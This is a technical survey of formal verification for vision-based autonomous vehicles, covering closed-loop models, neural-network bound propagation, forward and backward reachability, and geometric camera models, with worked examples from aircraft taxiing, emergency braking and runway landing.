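# Formal verification of vision-based autonomous systems: the main techniques and their trade-offs

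## The camera in the control loop and what verifying it means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs that were tried, a proof covers every run that a model of the system permits. Engineers have mature formal methods for classical control systems. Vehicles that rely on cameras, such as an aircraft that follows a taxiway or a car that brakes for an obstacle, are much harder to verify because their decisions depend on a neural network that processes the camera image, and nobody has an equation for how the vehicle's surroundings produce that image.

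Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) wrote *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, to their knowledge the first survey of the field. They limit it to techniques that aim at a guarantee for the whole vehicle rather than the network alone, and only briefly discuss how to design a controller that is safe from the start. Work from 2025 and 2026 has added to the methods they describe, but their way of dividing the vehicle into components still applies.

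### One step of the loop

Mitra and colleagues split the vehicle into four components. The sensor, here a camera, captures an image. The perception network turns the image into a state estimate, a few numbers such as "1.2 m left of the centreline, pointing 3° to the right". The controller turns the estimate into a steering or braking command. The dynamics, meaning the physics of the vehicle, turn the old state and the command into a new state. The camera then takes its next picture from the new position, so engineers call this a closed loop.

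In symbols, let s be the true state of the vehicle and let e be the environment: the light, the weather, the tyre marks on the tarmac and whatever else changes the picture without changing the state. Write c for the camera, p for the perception network, h for the controller and f for the dynamics. One step of the loop is then

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, h(p(c(sₜ, eₜ))))

The formula reads from the inside out. The image at step t is c(sₜ, eₜ). The network p turns that image into the state estimate ŝₜ, the controller h turns ŝₜ into a command, and f gives the vehicle's next state. The structure is the same from paper to paper, though the notation differs. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) uses nearly this formula, with the network and controller in a single block. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland,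 Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses four separate equations and treats the extra input to the sensor as noise.

The controller receives only the estimate ŝₜ, never the true state sₜ. An error in the estimate changes where the vehicle goes, which changes the next camera image and can make the next estimate worse. A single bad estimate may do no harm, but a run of errors in the same direction can steer an aircraft onto the grass. Good average accuracy on test images therefore does not show that the vehicle is safe, since much depends on where the errors occur and in what order.

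The environment eₜ also has a time index. Cai and colleagues let it take any permitted value at every step, so the light in their model could jump from noon to dusk between two frames, which real light doesn't do. This extra freedom doesn't invalidate a proof about all behaviours, since it only adds behaviours for the proof to cover, but it can make the proof fail where a more realistic model would have passed. It is more of a problem for a computed probability. A shadow that causes the network to make an error in one frame will probably still be there in the next, and a model that draws each error independently ignores this. Mitra and colleagues list perception models that account for the sequence of images among the open problems.

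### What counts as safe

The taxiing aircraft must never leave the taxiway. The relevant part of its state is the cross-track error (cte), the aircraft's distance from the centreline. If d is the distance from the centreline to the taxiway's edge, the aircraft is safe as long as |cte| ≤ d.

As a yes-or-no claim, this must hold at every step, for every starting state in some set I and every sequence of environments that the model permits. There is a tidier way to put it. The reachable set R contains all states that the closed loop can enter from I, and the unsafe set U contains all states with |cte| > d. The system is safe exactly when the two have no state in common:

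R ∩ U = ∅

As a probability, the same requirement becomes a query:

P=? [ F (|cte| > d) ]

The notation comes from PCTL, a logic for the probabilities of events over time. F means "eventually", so the query is for the probability that the aircraft ever crosses the edge. Someone still has to decide how low that probability must be.

In practice, a requirement that something never happen often has a time limit. Cai and colleagues check R only up to a last step, and a benchmark run may last 15 seconds. Some requirements also demand that the system reach a desired state. A braking car, for example, must come to a stop without hitting the obstacle. This combination is called a reach-avoid property.

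Computing R exactly is usually infeasible, so a verifier computes a larger set with a simpler shape, such as a box in the space of positions and headings. This over-approximation contains everything in R and possibly more. If the whole box stays on the taxiway, so does the aircraft. If a corner of the box extends past the edge, the result is inconclusive, because the real reachable set may not include that corner. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) therefore sorts the starting states of a taxiing aircraft into those guaranteed safe and those where the analysis is inconclusive. It has no "proven unsafe" category because an over-approximation cannot prove that a state is unsafe.

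A method is sound if it never declares a system safe when the model it analyses is unsafe. Even a program that answers "inconclusive" to every question is sound, so a method's usefulness also depends on how many states it can settle and how much computing time it needs. Soundness is also defined relative to the model rather than the vehicle. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, point out that guarantees built on simplified models of perception depend on rigid assumptions, for example that errors stay within a bound or follow one known distribution. If such an assumption fails while the vehicle is operating, even a correct proof doesn't guarantee that the vehicle is safe.

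### How strong a guarantee can be

The strongest claim is that the model never enters U, whatever the starting state and permitted environment. This claim needs no probabilities, but it can be too strong for a system that uses a neural network. The network will occasionally get an image badly wrong, and a single such error at a bad moment can make the claim false.

Verification can instead model the chance of each perception error and compute the probability that the vehicle ever becomes unsafe. Even an exact calculation can mislead if those error rates are wrong. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore require the model to be conservative, meaning that the probability of safety computed from it must be no higher than the real system's. A conservative model is the probabilistic counterpart of an over-approximation.

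Statistical confidence is easy to confuse with the probability being estimated. Suppose engineers run 300 independent simulations and the aircraft stays on the taxiway in all of them. If its true chance of leaving the taxiway were 1% or more per run, this result would occur less than 5% of the time. The engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%. The 1% is a bound on how often the aircraft leaves the taxiway, while the 95% describes how often this sampling method gives a correct bound.

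*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives both a probability of leaving the taxiway and a confidence interval around that probability. It computes the probability from the network's error rates, which it estimates from labelled images. The interval accounts for the uncertainty in estimating those rates from a finite set of images.

### Why the camera is the hard part

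If the controller read the true state directly, so that c(s, e) = s and the network p dropped out, established techniques could handle the controller and the dynamics, even complicated ones. The perception network makes the problem harder. Mitra and colleagues note that such networks can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic ones. But the network is at least a known function, and anyone with its weights can compute what p does to a given image.

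Nobody has such a file for c. The image depends on the vehicle's position, but also on the sun, the clouds, the paint, the dirt on the lens and the properties of the camera, and no equation links all of these to the value of a pixel. One state therefore corresponds to many images. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a flight simulator. Even if the aircraft stays in the same spot, its shadow enters the frame shortly after noon, moves across the image during the afternoon, and is much fainter under cloud.

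Avoiding the camera by proving something about all images directly would require specifying which images count. Cai and colleagues give the example "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead are predicted as such". People easily understand this sentence, but there is no known way to write it as a condition on pixels, because it covers every make of car, every kind of weather and every other object on the road. Katz and colleagues face the same difficulty with runways, where one would have to define every array of pixels that looks like a runway. If someone could write that definition, there would be less need for a neural network.

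The size of the input space is a further problem. A common technique divides this space into cells and checks each one. For a taxiing aircraft with two state variables, a 128 by 128 grid has 16,384 cells, which is manageable. For a greyscale image of 128 pixels, splitting each pixel's range in half gives 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

Much research on neural networks sidesteps all this by proving local robustness. The analyst takes one image x and shows that small changes to it make little difference to the output:

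if no pixel of x changes by more than δ, then p(x) changes by less than ε

This robustness property is precise, and tools exist to check it. But as Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) argue in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, it concerns one image at one instant, while closed-loop safety concerns many images in sequence. It also doesn't establish how large a δ the vehicle can tolerate. And robustness to faint noise gives no assurance about a long shadow, which changes some pixels by a large amount, in a pattern.

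No proof can cover every conceivable environment, so it has to specify the ones it does cover, usually called the operational design domain. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated mobility that follows an international standard, defines this as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on weather, place, time of day, and the kind of road or traffic. In the formula for the loop, the operational design domain restricts the values of e and of some of the states. In practice, "daylight, no heavy rain" still has to be turned into a set of images before a verifier can use it, which raises the problem of the missing equation for c again.

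### The taxiing aircraft and the braking car

Two examples recur throughout the literature, and both are simple enough to write out in full.

In the first, an aircraft taxies along a runway or taxiway with a camera on its wing. The perception network estimates the cross-track error and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline, from each image. A controller uses these estimates to steer back towards the centreline. Boeing developed a network called TaxiNet for an experimental system of this kind. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a version with 24 layers that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers per image.

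That is far more than most verification tools can handle, so much of the work uses a smaller network called TinyTaxiNet, introduced by Julian and colleagues. They cropped the sky and the aircraft's nose out of the picture, converted the rest to greyscale and divided it into 128 square boxes. In each box they kept only the average of the 16 brightest pixels, so that the runway markings would survive. The result is an image of 8 by 16 pixels. They also shifted every image to the same average brightness, to help the network cope with changes in the light. The network has three hidden layers with 32 simple units in total. A paper that reports verifying a vision-based taxiing system could be referring to either network, so it is worth checking which.

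Katz and colleagues give the motion of the aircraft in two lines. With position p (the cross-track error, not to be confused with the network p above), heading error θ and steering angle φ, each time step Δt changes the state as follows:

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

The speed v is 5 m/s and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 m. The controller sets φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂, where the hats mark the network's estimates. Suppose that the aircraft is at p = 2 m, parallel to the centreline, and that the steering law works in degrees. With a perfect estimate, the steering angle is −1.48° and the aircraft turns back towards the centreline at about 1.5° per second. If the network instead estimates that the aircraft is 1 m on the other side, the steering angle is +0.74° and the aircraft turns away from the centreline, so the camera takes the next image from slightly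 farther from it.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe the current form of the benchmark in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. The aircraft starts anywhere within 10 m of the centreline with a heading error of up to 10°, and it must stay within 10 m of the centreline for the next 16 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues use limits of 8 m and 35° of heading error, while the main requirement that Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues was to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because these definitions of "safe" differ, the results can't be compared directly.

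The second example is automatic emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, and the state consists of the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. In the benchmark that Cai and colleagues introduced, a network reads the distance from a camera frame of 32 by 32 pixels, rendered by the driving simulator CARLA. The speed comes from the car itself and is exact. A second network, trained by trial and error, takes both numbers and returns a braking command u between 0 and 1. Akinwande and colleagues write the step, which lasts a twentieth of a second, as

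d ← d − v Δt

v ← v − (2.53 + 5.40 u) Δt

The car is safe if v reaches zero before d does. Starting distances run up to 60 m and starting speeds up to 30 m/s. At full braking the car slows by 7.93 m/s every second, so from 30 m/s it needs about 57 m to stop. Many starting states therefore end in a collision even with perfect perception. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s cannot stop in time if the obstacle is 20 m away. A perfect verifier would prove some starting states safe and find a collision from each of the others.

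Cleaveland and colleagues study a variant in which perception reports whether it has detected an obstacle but not how far away it is, so the main concern is that it will miss one. Their detector is YOLO11, a general-purpose network for finding objects in images.

### What can stand in for the camera

Every technique has to put something with a definite mathematical description where the camera was. Some replace only c and keep the real network in the analysis, which then has to cope with the network's size. Others replace the whole chain from state to estimate, p(c(s, e)), so that the size of the network no longer matters, but then everything rests on how well the replacement matches the network's real errors. The main candidates are these:

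- A geometric camera model, which calculates the image from the position of the vehicle and a drawn three-dimensional scene. The network stays, and the claim covers all behaviours in that scene.
- A learned image generator, or perception surrogate, which produces images from states after training on examples. The network stays here too, and the claim covers every image that the generator can produce.
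- A perception contract, which replaces camera and network with a relation between the true state and the estimate, such as a limit on the error. An analyst can fit it to data, or work backwards from the safety requirement to find out what perception must deliver.
- A probabilistic abstraction, which replaces camera and network with a table of how often each true state leads to each estimate. The result is a probability.
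- A simulator, which renders the images while the real network runs unchanged. It can only ever try a sample of runs, so the result comes with statistical confidence.

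## Bounding what a neural network and a control loop can do

A proof about a vision-based system has to cover a set of images, usually an infinite one, and follow the perception network's outputs through the controller and the vehicle for many steps. Verification methods describe the set compactly, for example by the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and calculate limits on what the network can output for any image in the set.

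### Limits on the output of a network

Most networks in this field alternate between affine layers and ReLU layers. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, z = Wx + b. A ReLU layer then replaces every negative number with zero, giving max(0, z).

Interval bound propagation sends ranges through these layers instead of single numbers. In an affine layer, the largest possible sum takes the top of an input's range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. A ReLU unit cuts off whatever part of its range lies below zero. This costs about as much as running the network twice, but it ignores the fact that different units depend on the same input. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1:

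y = max(0, x + 0.5) − max(0, x)

The true output y always lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds the first unit by [0, 1.5] and the second by [0, 1], which gives [−1, 1.5] for y. But y cannot reach −1, because the first unit would have to output 0, which requires x ≤ −0.5, while the second outputs 1, which requires x = 1.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this by bounding each unit with straight lines in x rather than with constants. Affine layers need no approximation. A ReLU unit needs one only if its input z can be either positive or negative, and such a unit is called unstable. If z ranges from l to u, the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) is an upper bound, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound. In the example, the first unit is at most 0.75(x + 1) and the second is at least 0.75x. Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels x and gives y ≤ 0.75.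 The same reasoning with other slopes gives y ≥ −0.25.

Every choice of α is sound, but some give much tighter bounds than others. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the standard remedy, α-CROWN, which adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. α-CROWN runs well on graphics processors, which is the main reason linear bounds scale to large networks.

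An exact answer is also possible. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable unit with output h, one extra variable a, equal to 0 or 1, is enough:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, these constraints force h = z, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. A solver that maximises y under such constraints returns the true maximum, 0.5. With k unstable units, there are up to 2ᵏ ways to set the switches. Good solvers skip most of them, but the solving time can still grow exponentially with k.

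Branch and bound is a compromise between the two. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 0.6. The linear bound of 0.75 is too loose to prove it, so the verifier splits the problem by the sign of the second unit's input. For x ≥ 0, both units are active and y is exactly 0.5. For x ≤ 0, the second unit outputs zero, and intervals alone give y ≤ 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, so the requirement holds. If the bound on either half had been above 0.6, the verifier would have split that half again or searched it for a counterexample.

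In a real network, the choice of split matters a great deal. A verifier can halve the widest input range, or it can estimate how much splitting each unstable unit would improve the bound and split the one with the largest estimated improvement. An extension called β-CROWN incorporates the conditions created by each split into the linear bounds. Splitting on units rather than pixels is especially useful for images, because an image has too many pixels to split on, but a small set of similar images may leave few units unstable.

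### What a robustness proof covers

These tools can prove that a perception network is locally robust around a given image. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to use such a result to show that a control system is safe. They calculated intervals for every unit, tightened them with linear bounds, and then refined the intervals of selected units with linear or mixed-integer programs. To save time, they included only the few layers before the unit in each program instead of the whole network.

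Wang and colleagues tested this on a small network that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, treating its numerical output as a stand-in for a vehicle's state. Each pixel could change by up to 0.01. For the version with no activation function on its last layer, the outputs ranged from −0.09 to 1.19, and the worst error bound over 100 images ran from −0.25 to 0.29. That error is large for such a small disturbance, and they think much of it probably comes from the over-approximation rather than from the network.

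Their control experiment used a different system, a direct-current motor whose speed and current both had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. They assumed an estimation error of at most 0.05 in each quantity, a further disturbance of the same size, and a starting estimate of 0.45 for both. All four controllers were stable in the classical sense, meaning they would eventually settle, but one could not be verified safe over the next 15 steps. For another, the proof succeeded with errors up to 0.05 but failed at 0.1.

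The two halves of the method were never run together on one system. Wang and colleagues also assume that the network is perfectly accurate when nobody has disturbed the image. This assumption carries much of the argument, as one can see by splitting the estimation error into two parts:

estimate − truth = [p(disturbed image) − p(clean image)] + [p(clean image) − truth]

A robustness proof limits only the first bracket. A network that reports "on the centreline" for every image is robust because its output never changes, but it would let an aircraft roll off the taxiway. Proving global robustness, meaning robustness around every possible image rather than one at a time, would not rule out such a network. Global robustness is also much harder to prove, and Wang and colleagues note that the methods available to them only worked on small, simple networks.

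*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) measures errors against the true values, so it limits both brackets, though only near labelled images. It verifies a network that finds 23 points on a parked aircraft, from which a separate algorithm calculates the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. The paper converts tolerances on that result (10° for each rotation and 4, 4 and 20 metres for the three directions) into joint limits on the errors of all 23 points. A solver then uses a MILP to search for a network output that would break these limits. If the MILP has no solution, the network is robust on the set of images being checked.

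The set consists of one real image, up to four copies with a person or vehicle pasted in, and every blend of these images. It includes images with a half-transparent baggage cart at the chosen spot, but none with a solid cart a metre to the left. For changes in lighting, Luo and Liu allow brightness to vary by at most 2 levels out of 255 and contrast by at most 1%, far less than a passing cloud would cause.

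With one object placed clear of the aircraft, Luo and Liu certified 199 of 200 images at the full tolerance. At a tenth of the tolerance, they certified only 10 of 97, although random sampling found no violation in 86 of them. Images with objects in front of the aircraft were harder to certify. With four such objects, they certified 65 of 126 images at full tolerance, although sampling found no violation in any of the 126. They attribute the gap between the certification and sampling results to over-approximation. The average time per image at full tolerance ranged from 12 seconds to almost 4 minutes.

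These are strong results for a network with about 657,000 parameters, but they concern a parked aircraft. A moving vehicle will encounter images that are not close to any of the 200.

### How errors accumulate around the loop

To verify the loop, a tool starts with a set of states X₀ and bounds the state estimates that can arise from it, then the commands, then the next states. It encloses the next states in a new set X₁ and repeats the process from there. Each over-approximation is the starting point for the next, so any excess in one carries over to the next.

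A one-dimensional example shows how badly this can go. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centreline. At each step the controller corrects half of the estimated distance:

next x = x − 0.5 x̂

The estimate x̂ is always within 0.5 of x, and x starts anywhere in [−2, 2], so x̂ can be anywhere in [−2.5, 2.5]. If the analysis treats these two ranges as independent, the correction lies in [−1.25, 1.25] and the next x in [−3.25, 3.25], which makes the vehicle appear to be drifting away.

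The calculation is sound, but it includes a vehicle at x = 2 with an estimate of −2.5, an error of 4.5 where the assumption allows 0.5. To rule this out, write the estimate as x̂ = x + e, with e between −0.5 and 0.5. The step becomes

next x = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e

Now x contributes at most 1 in either direction and e at most 0.25, so the next x lies in [−1.25, 1.25]. The difference grows with every further step:

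| Step | x and x̂ treated as independent | Correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| 1 | [−3.25, 3.25] | [−1.25, 1.25] |
| 2 | [−5.13, 5.13] | [−0.88, 0.88] |
| 3 | [−7.94, 7.94] | [−0.69, 0.69] |

The middle and right-hand columns describe the same vehicle and network. In the middle column, the width of the interval grows by more than half at each step, without limit. In the right-hand column, the interval shrinks towards [−0.5, 0.5].

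Linear bounds preserve this kind of correlation because they can bound x̂ in terms of x, as in x − 0.5 ≤ x̂ ≤ x + 0.5, whereas an interval for x̂ has endpoints that don't depend on x. Wang and colleagues get the same benefit for their motor by combining the controller with the motor's equation before they apply either to a set. The state then enters the calculation once, and only the estimation error is treated as independent.

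With more than one state variable, the analysis can also lose the correlations between variables as it moves from one step to the next. After a second or two of steering, a taxiing aircraft that is off the centreline will usually be pointing back towards it. But a box made from a range of positions and a range of headings also contains an aircraft that is left of the centreline and pointing further left, so the analysis has to follow that aircraft at the next step too.

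Rotation causes a similar loss, known as the wrapping effect. Rotating a square by 45° and enclosing it in an upright square doubles the area. Eight such rotations return the original square to its starting position, but an analysis that encloses the result in a new upright square after each rotation ends with 256 times the original area.

### Splitting, unrolling and the time between steps

The simplest remedy is to cut the starting set into pieces and analyse each separately. In the example above, four pieces of width 1 shrink the range of the next x from [−3.25, 3.25] to [−1.75, 1.75], even if the analysis still treats x and x̂ as independent. Forty pieces shrink it to [−1.3, 1.3], close to the true answer. This works because x and x̂ can't differ by much if both come from a narrow range. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten per variable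 means 100 pieces for an aircraft's position and heading, and a million for a system with six variables.

Another approach is to unroll the loop. The analyst joins several copies of the network, controller and dynamics end to end and treats them as one large network that maps the starting state to the state several steps later. The analyst can then express bounds in terms of the starting state, which avoids the impossible combinations of state values introduced by drawing a box around the states after each step. However, the combined network is deeper and has more unstable units. For the braking car with its image generator, Cai and colleagues report unrolling at most three steps.

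The usual tools bound networks, but a vehicle's dynamics may also contain products and sines, as in the taxiing aircraft's v sin θ. CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, encloses each nonlinear part of the dynamics between linear bounds, so that the unrolled loop becomes a single graph that a network verifier can process. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a network unit, the starting set, or the set of states at some later step, choosing the split with the largest expected improvement. With the same number of pieces, allowing splits at later steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took somewhat more time.

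CLIPPER produced usable results for 10 of 12 problems from a 2025 competition for closed-loop verification tools. CORA, the best of the five other tools compared, did so for 8. On one problem, a cart stabilised by a rotating arm, CLIPPER took 0.7 seconds, while two tools based on mixed-integer programs took 562 and 984 seconds. On a model of a car steering to a target, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13, probably because CORA's sets, unlike CLIPPER's boxes, can rotate with the car. No tool solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables.

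None of these controllers uses a camera. They were so small that nearly all the looseness in the bounds came from the vehicle's dynamics, so CLIPPER never split a network unit on these problems. With a perception network, most of the looseness would probably come from the network instead.

The calculations so far describe the vehicle only at each control step, but a real vehicle also moves between steps. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and updates its controls ten times a second travels 2 metres between updates, so it could hit a cable even if every calculated position is clear of it. A discrete-time proof can rule out such a collision only if it also accounts for the motion between steps.

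Continuous-time analysis encloses the whole path during each interval. The tool Flow\* represents the state as a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. Computing the enclosure takes extra work and adds some looseness to the bounds. The competition problems come with continuous equations, which Akinwande and colleagues replaced with jumps along straight lines, adapting every tool to this version. They warn that a tool's performance in one setting may not carry over to the other. A guarantee for the straight-line version also doesn't automatically hold for the continuous equations, because the jumps only approximate the motion.

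### Starting from the unsafe states

Reachability analysis can also run backwards. The analyst starts with the unsafe states and works out which other states could lead to them. If the system cannot start in an unsafe state or in any state that could lead to one, it is safe.

Suppose that in the earlier example x is unsafe above 3 or below −3. The next x is at most 0.5x + 0.25, so it can exceed 3 only if x is already above 5.5. The same reasoning applies below −3. Every state that could lead to an unsafe state is therefore already unsafe, so a vehicle that starts in [−2, 2] stays safe for any number of steps, not just those in the table.

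From x = 6, the next x exceeds 3 for some estimation errors but not for others. It exceeds 3 for all of them only if x starts above 6.5. The analyst needs every state that *may* lead to an unsafe state, but for a goal, such as a car stopping before the obstacle, the analyst needs states that *must* lead there. An approximation therefore has to err on the large side in the first case and on the small side in the second.

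Backward analysis is particularly useful for checking obstacle avoidance. If a robot can pass a pillar on either side, its reachable set has a hole where the pillar stands. Forward analysis that encloses this set in a single box also covers the pillar, so a collision appears possible even when it isn't. Backward analysis avoids this problem by starting from the pillar and finding the states that could lead to it. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) uses this method to certify that a simplified ground robot avoids collision in a case where forward analysis fails.

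A neural network is hard to run in reverse. A ReLU unit that outputs zero might have had any negative input, and a layer with fewer outputs than inputs discards information. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) notes that analyzing a classical system backward takes only a change of variables, which a network controller rules out. Rober and colleagues therefore use the network only in the forward direction. They bound the commands it can issue across a region of candidate states, then use linear programs to find which of these states could reach the target under some command within the bounds. Rober, Katz and colleagues extend the approach to nonlinear dynamics in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022).

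The analyst doesn't know in advance where the predecessors are, so the region of candidates must be large, which loosens the bounds on the network and makes the resulting set too large. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) calculate a first set of predecessors, use it as the new region, and repeat until the set stops shrinking by much. For a model of a rotating aircraft with six state variables, this produced a set about 200 times smaller than a single pass did. Sets of states that *must* reach a goal are harder still to calculate. For these sets, the method guesses a box, often from sampled states, and keeps it only if a forward analysis proves that every state in it reaches the goal.

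The same work then combines both directions, running 47 of the steering-car problem's 50 steps forward from the start and 3 backward from the target set. For safety, each forward set must avoid the unsafe states, and the last one must also avoid every state from which the car could become unsafe in the remaining steps. For the goal, the last forward set must lie inside the set of states from which the car is certain to reach the target. Each analysis accumulates less excess because it covers only some of the steps.

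Combining forward and backward analysis saves time on some problems but not others. With the largest controller for the steering car, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds, while the combined method took 385 seconds for the goal and 409 for safety. For the cart with the rotating arm, forward analysis took 2 or 3 seconds and the combined method took several times longer. The combined method was also slower overall for the rotating aircraft. Akinwande and colleagues chose by hand how to divide the steps between forward and backward analysis, and they leave automating that choice to future work.

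### Why tools for controllers stop short of the camera

Verisig and NNV are two well-known tools for verifying closed loops that contain a neural network. Verisig translates the network into equations that Flow\* can analyse together with the vehicle's equations. NNV propagates sets through the network layer by layer, then uses the resulting commands in a reachability analysis of the dynamics. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), NNV supports both fully connected networks and convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

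The inability to process an image network is only part of the explanation. These tools were made for controllers that receive the state directly, where the set of states from the previous step is also the set of inputs to the network. With a camera in between, the tool also needs a set containing every image those states could produce, and layer-by-layer calculation inside the network cannot supply it.

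Some sensors are easy to describe with a formula. A LiDAR measures distances with laser beams, and if a robot is at distance d from a straight wall, a beam at angle φ to the perpendicular travels d/cos φ to reach it. An analyst can write this formula for every beam, place the formulas in front of the network and continue as before. Luo and Liu cite several closed-loop studies that use LiDAR readings and networks with only a few hidden layers, but they find few that deal directly with camera images.

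The networks that read images are also usually much larger than controllers, which makes verification harder even when someone supplies an equation for the images. Akinwande and colleagues ran the competition problems on a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card, and eight of the ten that CLIPPER solved took less than 80 seconds each. Their experiments on the braking car, where a small image generator replaces the camera, took 120 hours of processor time on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip.

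## Geometric models of the camera and the scene

For some scenes, an analyst can use geometry to compute the set of images that a closed-loop verifier needs. For example, a runway has two straight edges of known length, and a road sign has a standard shape. If the analyst knows where such objects are and how the camera works, they can calculate the image at any vehicle position.

### The pinhole formula

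In the pinhole model of a camera, light travels in a straight line from each point of the scene through one tiny hole onto the sensor. Suppose that a point lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres in front of it. The point appears in the image at column u and row v:

u = u₀ + f X / Z

v = v₀ + f Y / Z

Here (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image and f is the focal length measured in pixels. To get X, Y and Z from map coordinates, the analyst subtracts the camera's position and rotates the result to match the direction the camera points. The camera then rounds u and v down to whole pixels.

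Take a camera with 640 by 480 pixels, each 15 micrometres wide, and a focal length of 8 mm. This gives f ≈ 533 pixels and an image centre of (320, 240). An aircraft flies level towards a runway that is 40 m wide and 3,000 m long. It is on the extended centreline, 50 m up and 1,000 m short of the runway, so the near left corner is at X = −20, Y = 50 and Z = 1,000:

u = 320 + 533 × (−20) / 1,000 ≈ 309.3

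v = 240 + 533 × 50 / 1,000 ≈ 266.7

The corner falls in column 309, row 266. The far left corner, at Z = 4,000, falls at (317.3, 246.7). In the image, the left edge of the runway is the straight line between these two points.

The division by Z makes the formula nonlinear, and the rounding makes the image change in jumps. The near corner stays in column 309 if the aircraft drifts half a metre to the right, but moves to column 308 if the aircraft drifts a full metre.

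### A camera written as a neural network

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) turns the pinhole formula into a neural network with hand-calculated weights. It joins this network to a landing controller, a second network that maps an image directly to a command. The combined network maps aircraft state to a command, and ordinary network verifiers can process it.

The camera model renders only the two long edges of the runway, in black and white. A pixel is 1 if an edge passes through it and 0 otherwise.

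A ReLU network cannot divide exactly, so Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe the aircraft's state by the image positions of the ends of the runway edge (309.3, 266.7, 317.3 and 246.7 in the example above) instead of by height and distance. This moves the division by Z into the equations of motion, which the network verifier does not process.

It remains to decide which pixels the line between the two ends passes through. Each pixel is a small square with four sides. The line crosses a side AB if A and B lie on opposite sides of the line, and the two ends of the line lie on opposite sides of AB. Each of these tests compares the signs of two numbers, a and b, and ReLU units can do this exactly:

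a and b have the same sign if |a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0, where |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The numbers a and b are weighted sums of the image positions, except for one product term, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry supply as an extra input. The construction uses 68 ReLU units per pixel for each runway edge, or about 35,000 units for two edges in a 16 by 16 image and about 42 million in a 640 by 480 image.

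To verify the closed loop, Santa Cruz and Shoukry cut the state space into cubes and choose a tolerance μ. They then build a finite model in which each cube leads to every cube that the aircraft could reach next, provided that the commands within a cube differ by at most μ from the command at its centre. They raise μ as long as this model stays safe. Finally, a network verifier has to prove, cube by cube, that the commands stay within μ of the command at the centre. They chose μ first, rather than calculating how much the commands vary, because they expected existing bounds on that variation to be too loose.

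In the experiment, the aircraft flies at a constant 25 m/s, always heads towards the runway and controls only its pitch. The controller has two layers of 128 units, and the images are 16 by 16 pixels. Building and checking the finite model took from 2,000 seconds at the smallest tolerance to 7,000 seconds at the largest, 1.1 radians per second. The network verifier then took an average of 76 seconds per cube. At that rate, all 4,096 cubes in the grid would take about three and a half days. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report times for 100 random cubes and for cubes 1 to 500, and conclude that the controller is safe.

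The aircraft only had to avoid one unsafe region, around a height of 200 m and a steep pitch angle. The check of the finite model covered 20 steps, or 2 seconds of flight, and doesn't establish that the aircraft lands on the runway.

The method would need far more computing time for larger images. Because the cubes are one pixel wide in the new coordinates, a 128 by 128 image would need about 2 million of them. Even if each check still took 76 seconds, checking them all would take five years of computing time.

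### Positions that share an image

The rounding that makes images jump can also be useful, because it keeps them constant between jumps. In the runway example, the near corner stays in the same column as long as the aircraft remains within a band 1.9 m wide. If every pixel stays the same throughout a region of space, a deterministic network gives the same output throughout that region.

Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, call this an image-invariant region. They apply the idea to a road-following drone in three-dimensional scenes whose surfaces are made of triangles, as in computer graphics. They aim to prove that every trajectory from a starting region reaches a target region without hitting an obstacle. They also give a search procedure that collects unsafe trajectories.

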